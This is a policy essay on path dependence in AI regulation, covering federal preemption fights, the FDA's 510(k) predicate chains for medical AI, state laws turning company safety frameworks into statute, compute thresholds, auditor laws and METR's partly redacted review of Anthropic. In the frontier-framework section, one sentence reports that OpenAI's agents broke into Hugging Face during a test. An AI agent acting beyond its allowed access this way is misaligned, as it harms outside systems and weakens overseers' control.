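Callander's loop, in which an industry grows, gains power and then blocks regulation, would be easiest to see in political spending. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework and opposes candidates who support stricter state rules. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helped to found that supports AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments, and each side's final spending on the midterms may differ considerably.

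The funding imbalance was about five to one, but two leading AI developers, or people who run them, paid for opposite messages. Callander suggested that such rival lobbying within an industry might give policymakers better information. Anthropic has also argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

Before the elections, Leicht wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a public backlash against AI was as easy to predict as a Congress paralysed by fear of the industry's spending. So far the spending has not secured federal preemption of state AI laws. It is harder to know whether it has frightened individual members, because legislators who drop a bill to avoid attack adverts rarely admit it.

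Even if the spending succeeded, it would be evidence of path dependence only if permissive rules had produced the money behind it. Andreessen Horowitz was wealthy before any state regulated frontier models, and AI companies have raised their money mainly from investors betting on the technology. These facts fit ordinary lobbying better than path dependence. Path dependence would become more plausible if a freeze passed and companies then used the money it saved them to lobby for its renewal.

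### Feedback or gridlock?

Congress has also failed to pass most other AI legislation, so its failure to preempt state laws needs no special explanation. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid or override a presidential veto. This rigidity predates AI and does not increase as states enact laws. It probably explains much of what happened to the March framework and the bills that followed.

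Senators deliberately rejected the moratorium on state AI laws; procedural barriers don't explain its defeat. The budget bill containing it needed only a simple majority to pass the Senate, and 99 senators voted to remove the provision.

There are also some signs of feedback. Proposals became narrower as state laws accumulated, from a ban on almost all state AI regulation to a plan that would keep every stronger law. Companies that already comply with California's rules have less to gain from abolishing them, which may be why OpenAI came to support a similar law in Illinois after opposing earlier ones. But Obernolte also needed a Democratic partner, and Trahan agreed to take part only after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The elections then strengthened the Democrats' position. Any of these could have narrowed the proposals even without feedback.

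The states have kept their power to regulate AI, so nobody has had to restore it. The country still lacks a federal agency that can set detailed rules for frontier developers and license their auditors. Trahan's floor would add one and still allow stricter state laws, but it would prevent states from testing looser rules. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. If a state required more frequent audits than Congress did but let companies keep the results secret, a court might have to decide which law protects people more.

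## Medical AI and the American clearance system based on older devices

The EU and Colorado rewrote AI rules before they applied to anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, regulates medical AI under a system for medical devices that Congress set up in 1976. If using a rule entrenches it, the effect should be easier to see after fifty years of use.

### How one device opens the way for the next

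The law sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Most medical AI falls into the middle one and usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

The maker first chooses a predicate. As *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains, this choice establishes the new device's classification, the special controls it must meet and the information needed to judge equivalence. Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular performance test. The maker then shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise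 no new kind of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Reviewers can pause the application to ask for more data. Once they clear the device, later makers can use it as a predicate.

A low- or moderate-risk device that resembles nothing on the market can go through the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges it on evidence about the device itself. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which often involves clinical trials.

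Software that looks for broken bones offers a short example of a predicate chain. In 2018 the FDA authorised Imagen's OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. It had no suitable predicate, so it went through De Novo. Two years later Imagen used OsteoDetect as the predicate for FractureDetect, which also covers other bones, including the hip and shoulder. In 2022 the French company Gleamer used FractureDetect as the predicate for BoneView, which added the ribs and parts of the spine. In four years, the chain had grown from one joint to most of the skeleton. BoneView inherited a device type, a set of special controls and a standard of comparison from its predecessors, but each maker still had to submit its own test results.

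This process is path dependent. Every clearance adds a possible predicate, which makes it more likely that the next maker will find a close match. Learning effects reinforce this, since companies and reviewers get better at a procedure they use regularly.

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The table also includes review times from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a study of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

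| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices by September 2026 | Median review time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) | 151 days |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | 40 (2.5%) | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) | None in the sample |

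The 2024 devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had themselves been cleared through 510(k). Half the predicates had been on the market for less than about two years. Only 14 were the main predicate for more than one of the year's new devices, so makers are drawing on many different predicates rather than a few well-known ones. The sample is incomplete because the FDA later added more devices to its list for that year.

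The 96% share somewhat overstates the lock-in. De Novo is meant for the first device of a type, and later ones can use 510(k), so even a popular De Novo route would account for few devices. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* identified 48 American AI devices for detection, diagnosis or triage by June 2021, of which four had come through De Novo and 44 through 510(k).

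It is also debatable whether anyone intended this result, which affects whether it counts as path dependence in Sydow and colleagues' sense. In 1976 Congress mainly wanted new devices to face the same rules as similar ones already in use, and it did not design 510(k) to test novel technology. But in 1990, after watching the FDA apply the system for fourteen years, it wrote the substantial-equivalence test into the statute. 510(k) therefore dominates partly because predicates accumulated and partly by deliberate choice.

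### What passes down the chain

Small differences can add up over several generations of devices. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their predicates. More than a third descended from first-generation devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and they considered this a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

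Older predicates without AI are still common, making up 50 of the 141 predicates that Almarie and colleagues identified for 2024. Comparing a new device with one of these reveals little about problems particular to AI, such as poor performance on patients who differ from those in the training data. The public summaries often omit information that would help readers assess such problems. Only 26 of the 168 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people whose data the maker used, and only 49 gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears).

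Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device authorised by early December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, only three of which were tested on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death or serious illness. They argue that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. This is plausible, but they did not trace which older devices each clearance relied on. Their search also depended on links in FDA summaries, which may omit some trials, and a device without a registered trial may still have been tested extensively on stored images.

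Recall records give a rough idea of what goes wrong after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

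The link between clinical evidence and recalls looks weaker in a later study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The difference is much smaller in their statistical model, which accounts for other features. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, the model estimates a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Hardware was a better predictor. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs, so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

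Neither study can show that predicates cause recalls. Only 61 AI devices have ever reached the market by another route, and those devices are more novel or riskier, so researchers have no good comparison group. This is a drawback of low diversity in policy options, because a system that relies almost entirely on one method produces little evidence about the others.

### The 2011 advice to start again

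The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the system. The institute's committee published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* in July 2011 and recommended replacing 510(k). Nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the devices on the market in 1976, so the committee reasoned that a chain of comparisons leading back to them could not establish that a new device was safe and effective. It thought the FDA should stop spending money on trying to fix 510(k) and design a new framework that gathered better evidence before and after sale. It did not conclude that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

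The FDA replied that it did not intend to abolish 510(k), and the device industry opposed the idea too. Replacing 510(k) would have needed an act of Congress. In 2012 Congress renewed the fees that help pay for device reviews and left 510(k) in place.

The clearance system itself probably produced some of this opposition, because by 2011 thousands of products depended on it and makers had planned their next ones around existing predicates. But the committee had also left the design of the replacement to others, so Congress had no finished alternative to adopt, and a legislator could reasonably prefer to keep the existing system despite its flaws.

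The 2012 law did make one alternative to 510(k), De Novo review, easier to use by letting makers apply for it directly. Before then, they generally had to apply for 510(k) clearance and fail first. OsteoDetect and other new types of AI have since used the direct route. The committee had suggested looking into a modified De Novo process that could replace much of 510(k). Instead, devices authorized through De Novo can serve as new predicates for 510(k) clearance.

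### Certifying the maker instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began piloting a different approach to software, called Pre-Cert. Developers may update software every few weeks, which is a poor fit for product-by-product review. The FDA proposed to assess the company first, looking at how it tests code, handles complaints and fixes faults. A company that did well would get a shorter review for each product, or in some cases none, and would share data on how its products performed in use.

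RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health* lists the nine companies that took part as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA tested the method on past applications. It also planned to try the method on new ones by preparing a mock Pre-Cert file alongside the normal application and comparing the two. The normal review still decided whether a product could go on sale.

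The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes the approach as "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". One difficulty was that the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies, because a federal paperwork law requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions. The FDA also could not make participants provide more than existing law required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

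Predicates caused another difficulty for the Pre-Cert pilot. The FDA had confined formal use of the new approach to De Novo applications, which left few products to test. If it had authorised one of them on Pre-Cert terms, it would have had to write special controls based on the pilot, and these would have applied to every later device that was substantially equivalent, including products from companies that had never joined. For example, if Fitbit had won authorisation for a new heart monitor on condition that it send the FDA monthly performance data, a small competitor with an equivalent monitor would have had to send the same data.

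This is a complementarity effect, because the rule for authorising new devices was tied to the rule for copying them. But legal obstacles only partly explain the result. The Pre-Cert pilot's early appraisals had no fixed criteria and produced results too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA also found that a company appraisal could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A good software company can still build a poor cancer detector. Even with a new law, Pre-Cert would have needed much more work before anyone could call it superior.

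The precertification pilot gave device makers no new way to reach the market. The FDA asked for new powers that would add a route and leave the existing routes in place. Silverman's *Digital Health Precertification* also argues for reviving precertification with more support from Congress. Silverman used to enforce the existing rules as head of the FDA's compliance work on devices.

### Approving changes in advance

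Three months after the pilot ended, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans as part of a large spending law. Under the ordinary rules, a maker that significantly changes a cleared device has to apply again. With a plan, the maker describes in the original application what it intends to change and how it will test the changes and control the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

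For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan would specify which images the maker may use, how accurate the retrained version must be on a separate test set, and what happens if it falls short. Extending the program to look for tumours would still need a new application because it would be a new use.

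The reform avoided the obstacles that had stopped the other two. It did not threaten anyone's existing clearance, it gave the FDA an explicit legal basis, and it saved makers time without removing the first review. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Congress layered a new instrument on top of 510(k). It also made a small change to the chain of predicates. A later maker may use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under the plan, so unreviewed changes can't become the starting point for the next device.

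Makers have been slow to take up the option. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had plans. They suggest that companies were still unsure how to write one. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI only in December of that year, so later figures may well be higher.

Congress did restore choice in one narrow area, software updates. The plans give makers a usable alternative to repeated applications, and a better one if the goal is to get improvements to patients quickly while the FDA still checks the method. Nobody has yet measured whether devices with plans are safer. The plans also make 510(k) more attractive by easing one of its main drawbacks for software, so they may strengthen the system that the Institute of Medicine wanted to replace.

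### The refused exemption and the case for 510(k)

Some companies want to go further. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of imaging AI. It asked the agency to let companies with a previous clearance for certain kinds of radiology software launch similar products without a new 510(k), provided they had a plan for monitoring them after sale. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) explains that the law already allows the FDA to exempt medium-risk (Class II) devices if other controls can reasonably assure their safety. The agency could therefore grant such an exemption without going to Congress.

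The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it. RSNA, a society of radiologists, pointed out that the petition would have covered new products as well as small modifications. The FDA's main reason was that clearance of one device reveals little about how well its maker will develop the next. Someone who can build and test a program for finding strokes may not know how to assemble suitable data for breast cancer. Under the petition, makers would also have judged for themselves whether their monitoring plans matched the risks, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate individual plans.

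The reply also contained some of the best evidence in favour of 510(k). The FDA looked at every device cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Reviewers had put each application on hold partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market. This suggests the review is more than a formality, although one product code may not be typical and the FDA chose the example to support its own decision.

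Defenders of 510(k) also point to its speed. The median review takes 151 days, less than half the time for De Novo, and patients can't benefit from a useful cancer detector until it is cleared. Part of the gap must come from the products, since reviewers have more to work out with a new type of device. Predictability is a better argument, especially for small companies. A maker can read the special controls and summaries for earlier devices and learn roughly what tests the FDA will expect, which makes it easier to budget and raise money. Most AI devices also have no recall on record.

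If a cleared device proves dangerous, makers usually recall it themselves, and the FDA can order a recall when serious harm is likely. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the FDA explained in its answer to Harrison.ai why that can be difficult. When software flags a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy. If the software misses a cancer, nobody may find out for years. A low recall rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety for diagnostic AI than for a pump that visibly stops working. Recalls can also take years to resolve. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

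When the FDA refused the petition, it suggested that device makers use change control plans to achieve some of what they wanted. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* welcomes the agency's engagement and acknowledges the value of those plans. The episode does not look like lock-in, because officials considered an alternative they had the power to adopt, gave reasons for thinking it worse, and had the support of most commenters.

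### Rules for devices that have no ancestor

The FDA has also changed which software needs clearance, while leaving the 510(k) test as it was. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians, and said it would not enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation, as long as the clinician can check the reasoning. Counts of authorised devices therefore cover only part of the AI that hospitals use.

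Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to compare with older devices. According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device based on it by September 2026. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can give a different answer each time and may cover hundreds of conditions, so a comparison with a program that finds wrist fractures would mean little.

On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of generative AI medical devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests requiring some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. Such a test would measure performance directly, without depending on the quality of an older product. The paper also proposes judging risk by how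 independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports these two measures of risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

The FDA has more freedom with generative devices than it has had with most medical AI, because the first authorisations will probably go through De Novo. That freedom may not last long, because once the agency has authorised one generative device and written special controls for it, later makers can claim equivalence, and the first set of tests will become the standard for later devices. If those tests are poor, the FDA would face the same problem as in Pre-Cert, where terms written for one product would have bound all its successors.

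It is also uncertain whether the agency has enough staff to do this well. DLA Piper's *2025 FDA in Focus and 2026 Outlook* notes that job cuts in 2025 reportedly removed a fifth of the FDA's full-time staff. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. However, guidance cannot create a new legal route.

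Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when Pre-Cert began, wants Congress to create a new regulatory framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes the proposal as a middle course between treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. The framework would give researchers a sizeable group of medical AI systems under different rules, which they now lack, and they could compare its results with those of 510(k) devices.

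## Company safety frameworks that became law

Developers in the United States do not need a government agency's approval to release a frontier model, whereas the FDA reviews most medical AI before it can be sold. The main control on frontier models is a frontier safety framework, a document in which the developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and by July 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring them.

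### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

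At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks too. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The EU then gave the design a legal role. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that describes one way to comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code write a framework, define their own risk tiers, and send the AI Office a report on each model. Those that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

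California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits.

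| Text | Who sets the risk thresholds | Who assesses the model | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023 | Developer | Developer | Comment on whatever the developer publishes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developer, with advice from governments where appropriate | Developer, with outside evaluators where appropriate | Governments can complain but have no power to enforce |
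| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developer | Developer, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | The AI Office can evaluate the model itself and order changes |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developer | Developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Developer | Developer | The attorney general can seek fines |
| Illinois's law, 2026 | Developer | Developer | The attorney general can seek fines, and auditors check compliance from 2028 |

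State laws made developers' safety promises legally binding. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million under California's SB 53, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. But developers still decide what to promise, and SB 53 lets them weaken a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The laws therefore give companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

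The European version departs furthest from self-assessment. The developer first judges whether a model is safe enough, but since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to investigate that judgement and restrict or withdraw the model. That power comes from the AI Act, so it also applies to companies that refuse to sign the code.

### Why the same design kept winning

By the time California passed SB 53, the largest developers already employed people to write safety frameworks, run tests and draft reports. The bill mostly required documents that these companies were already producing, and Anthropic endorsed it. A different kind of law would have made part of this work useless, so learning effects gave the companies a reason to prefer the design they knew.

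Legislators also copied each other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled "in significant part" on those of California and New York. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after securing amendments that brought it close to California's text. Copying saves drafting time and gives companies less to object to, since they already have to comply elsewhere. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Each copy also makes the next one more attractive, a coordination effect.

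Expectations probably helped as well. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as compliant with California's rules. After Illinois acted, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) told the law firm's clients that the three states had created "what is essentially a national framework". Forecasts like this can help create the standard they predict if clients build to it and then ask other states to match it.

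All three mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured their strength. A good rival explanation is that some of the people involved wanted this outcome. At the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's policy as a prototype for regulation. Anthropic's part in this therefore looks more like the deliberate steering that Garud and colleagues describe than like unintended path dependence.

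California's legislators may also have chosen the design on its merits. A June 2025 report by experts Newsom had asked for advice recommended both transparency and third-party checks. Legislators adopted the transparency but removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 from an earlier draft of SB 53. The experts' advice therefore explains why the law relies on disclosure but not why it lacks audits.

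The first of these statutes is little more than a year old, and Illinois has already added a major duty to the text it borrowed. Both facts fit the formation phase of path dependence better than the lock-in phase that follows it.

### The proposals that lost

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but they would also have needed independent audits and a way to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have sued them if they did.

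Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his explanation that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 figure and also applies regardless of the setting, though its duties are much lighter. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian members of Congress had opposed SB 1047, so lobbying probably contributed to its defeat. New York's bill was also made lighter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

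Licensing would have gone further by requiring a developer to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan plan that September. Critics feared licensing would protect the companies that could afford to apply and shut out developers who release their models openly. They also doubted that any agency had the expertise to judge an application.

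The objection about expertise was fair in 2023, but the lack of a licensing system can help keep it true. Without one, an agency has little reason to hire people who can judge frontier models, so those people keep working for the developers. Legislators then find it natural to leave the judgement with the developers too. This could be a feedback loop, though Congress passes so little AI legislation that gridlock alone would explain the absence of a federal licence.

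Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm caused by its model even if it had been careful. One advantage is that no official needs to decide in advance which models are safe. Critics argue that victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, that developers may hold back useful products, and that no company could pay for a catastrophe. The European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI in 2020. The Commission proposed a weaker, fault-based directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

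One form of strict liability has survived in the EU's revised product liability law, which covers software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Courts have yet to decide what makes a general-purpose model defective, so it is unknown how well the law will work for such models. European legislators who want to try liability again will still have this law to build on.

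### Counting operations

Most of these laws decide which models they cover by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. That figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state bills were using the figure.

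There were good reasons to choose this measure. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training begins, and the threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford that much. More computing had also produced more capable models fairly reliably.

The measure ages because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace it falls to a tenth in about 27 months:

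8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

A model that took just over 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 could then have an equally capable successor in April 2028 that takes just over 10^25. Only the older model would fall under California's law. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

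The threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, and both failures are cases of policy drift. As chips become cheaper, companies will train more models with over 10^25 operations, including some that are unremarkable by then, and the EU's specialists would spend time on those too.

The largest developers' newest models will probably exceed either threshold for years. The thresholds will first miss companies a year or two behind them whose models reach abilities that seemed dangerous when legislators chose the number. California's law would miss many of these companies anyway, since its main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

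The threshold is much easier to change in the EU than in California. The Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses none. In California only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, although the state's Department of Technology must advise it every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to do so.

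SB 1047, which California rejected, was harder on developers, but its threshold would have been easier to correct because a state agency could have set a new figure by regulation from 2027. Copying between states has since added another obstacle to changing the threshold. If California alone lowered its number, it would no longer match New York's and compliance would be more complicated. Companies could object on that ground even if everyone agreed that the old number was out of date.

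### The case for convergence

Some of the convergence may have happened because the design is good. Developers know more about their own models than legislators do, and the relevant tests change quickly. If Congress had written specific tests into a statute in 2023, companies might still be running them on models that had long been able to pass them easily. Companies can revise a framework in weeks. A law that requires a process without fixing its contents is also less sensitive to error, a quality Collingridge recommended.

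The design is also quick to put into effect. SB 53 came into force about three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU's high-risk rules still lack most of their standards. A company can use largely the same framework in California, New York and the EU, and spend the money it saves on testing. DLA Piper adds that a disclosure in one state benefits people in every other state, because anyone can read it.

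Without these laws, the companies' safety commitments might have remained voluntary. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. Turning these commitments into law gave governments something to enforce while Congress was passing no such legislation.

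This argument is strong on cost and speed but weaker on safety, because the number of governments that adopt a design is poor evidence that it works when most of them copied it from one another. The developer also has most of the flexibility. OpenAI had been working under its own framework for more than two years when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. That September, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

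### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, which they must do every year from 1 January 2028. According to DLA Piper, the auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The law requires the auditor to have suitable experience and access to all the necessary material. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to verification.

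The audit changes who judges compliance, but the developer still largely decides what is safe. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tasks, counted the results honestly and added the safeguards. The audit doesn't cover whether the threshold should have been a tenth of the tasks instead. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass every year, which would be a form of proxy compliance.

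The state will also see less than the auditor does. Before sending the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, the developer may make any cuts it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the published version, it must describe and justify those cuts as far as these concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report.

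California Governor Newsom signed two laws on third-party AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers. It also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

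SB 813 became somewhat less ambitious before it passed, and the focus of its audits shifted from the AI model to the company's procedures. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version relied on a state commission for AI standards and safety and covered audits of the AI system itself, including against an "advanced safety standard" that could have gone beyond existing law. Xinhua reports that the final laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

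The same thing happened faster in Virginia. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) summarises a bill under which a state agency would have licensed verification organisations. The version that passed only required a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws, while OpenAI supported them. The association argued that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. Its concern about timing is reasonable, but waiting for a common standard would further entrench the current method of self-assessment.

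Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but has no official list of approved auditors. California will have such a list, though SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire anyone from it. A developer could meet its Illinois duty by choosing an auditor that California has approved. This might work well, but it depends on companies voluntarily choosing strict auditors.

As of December 2026, these laws have not reopened policy options, because neither the Illinois audits nor the California registry has started. They may eventually do so by creating a group of experienced people outside the companies whom a future licensing agency could hire. But they could also make other approaches harder to adopt, because auditing firms that earn their living by checking frameworks will have a reason to defend them against alternatives.

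Mills reports that on 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects these to include outside evaluators, independent verification of frameworks, and reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. The order only asks for recommendations, but it suggests that California is still open to further safety measures after the laws of 2025.

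### What METR could and could not check

A voluntary review at Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn with good access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can assess the risks. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for such acceleration, so the company had been judging for itself whether it had crossed that threshold.

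According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

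The main published measurement, a composite of many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The published numbers therefore leave a lot of doubt, and METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers cannot see.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Before METR had reached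 any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable.

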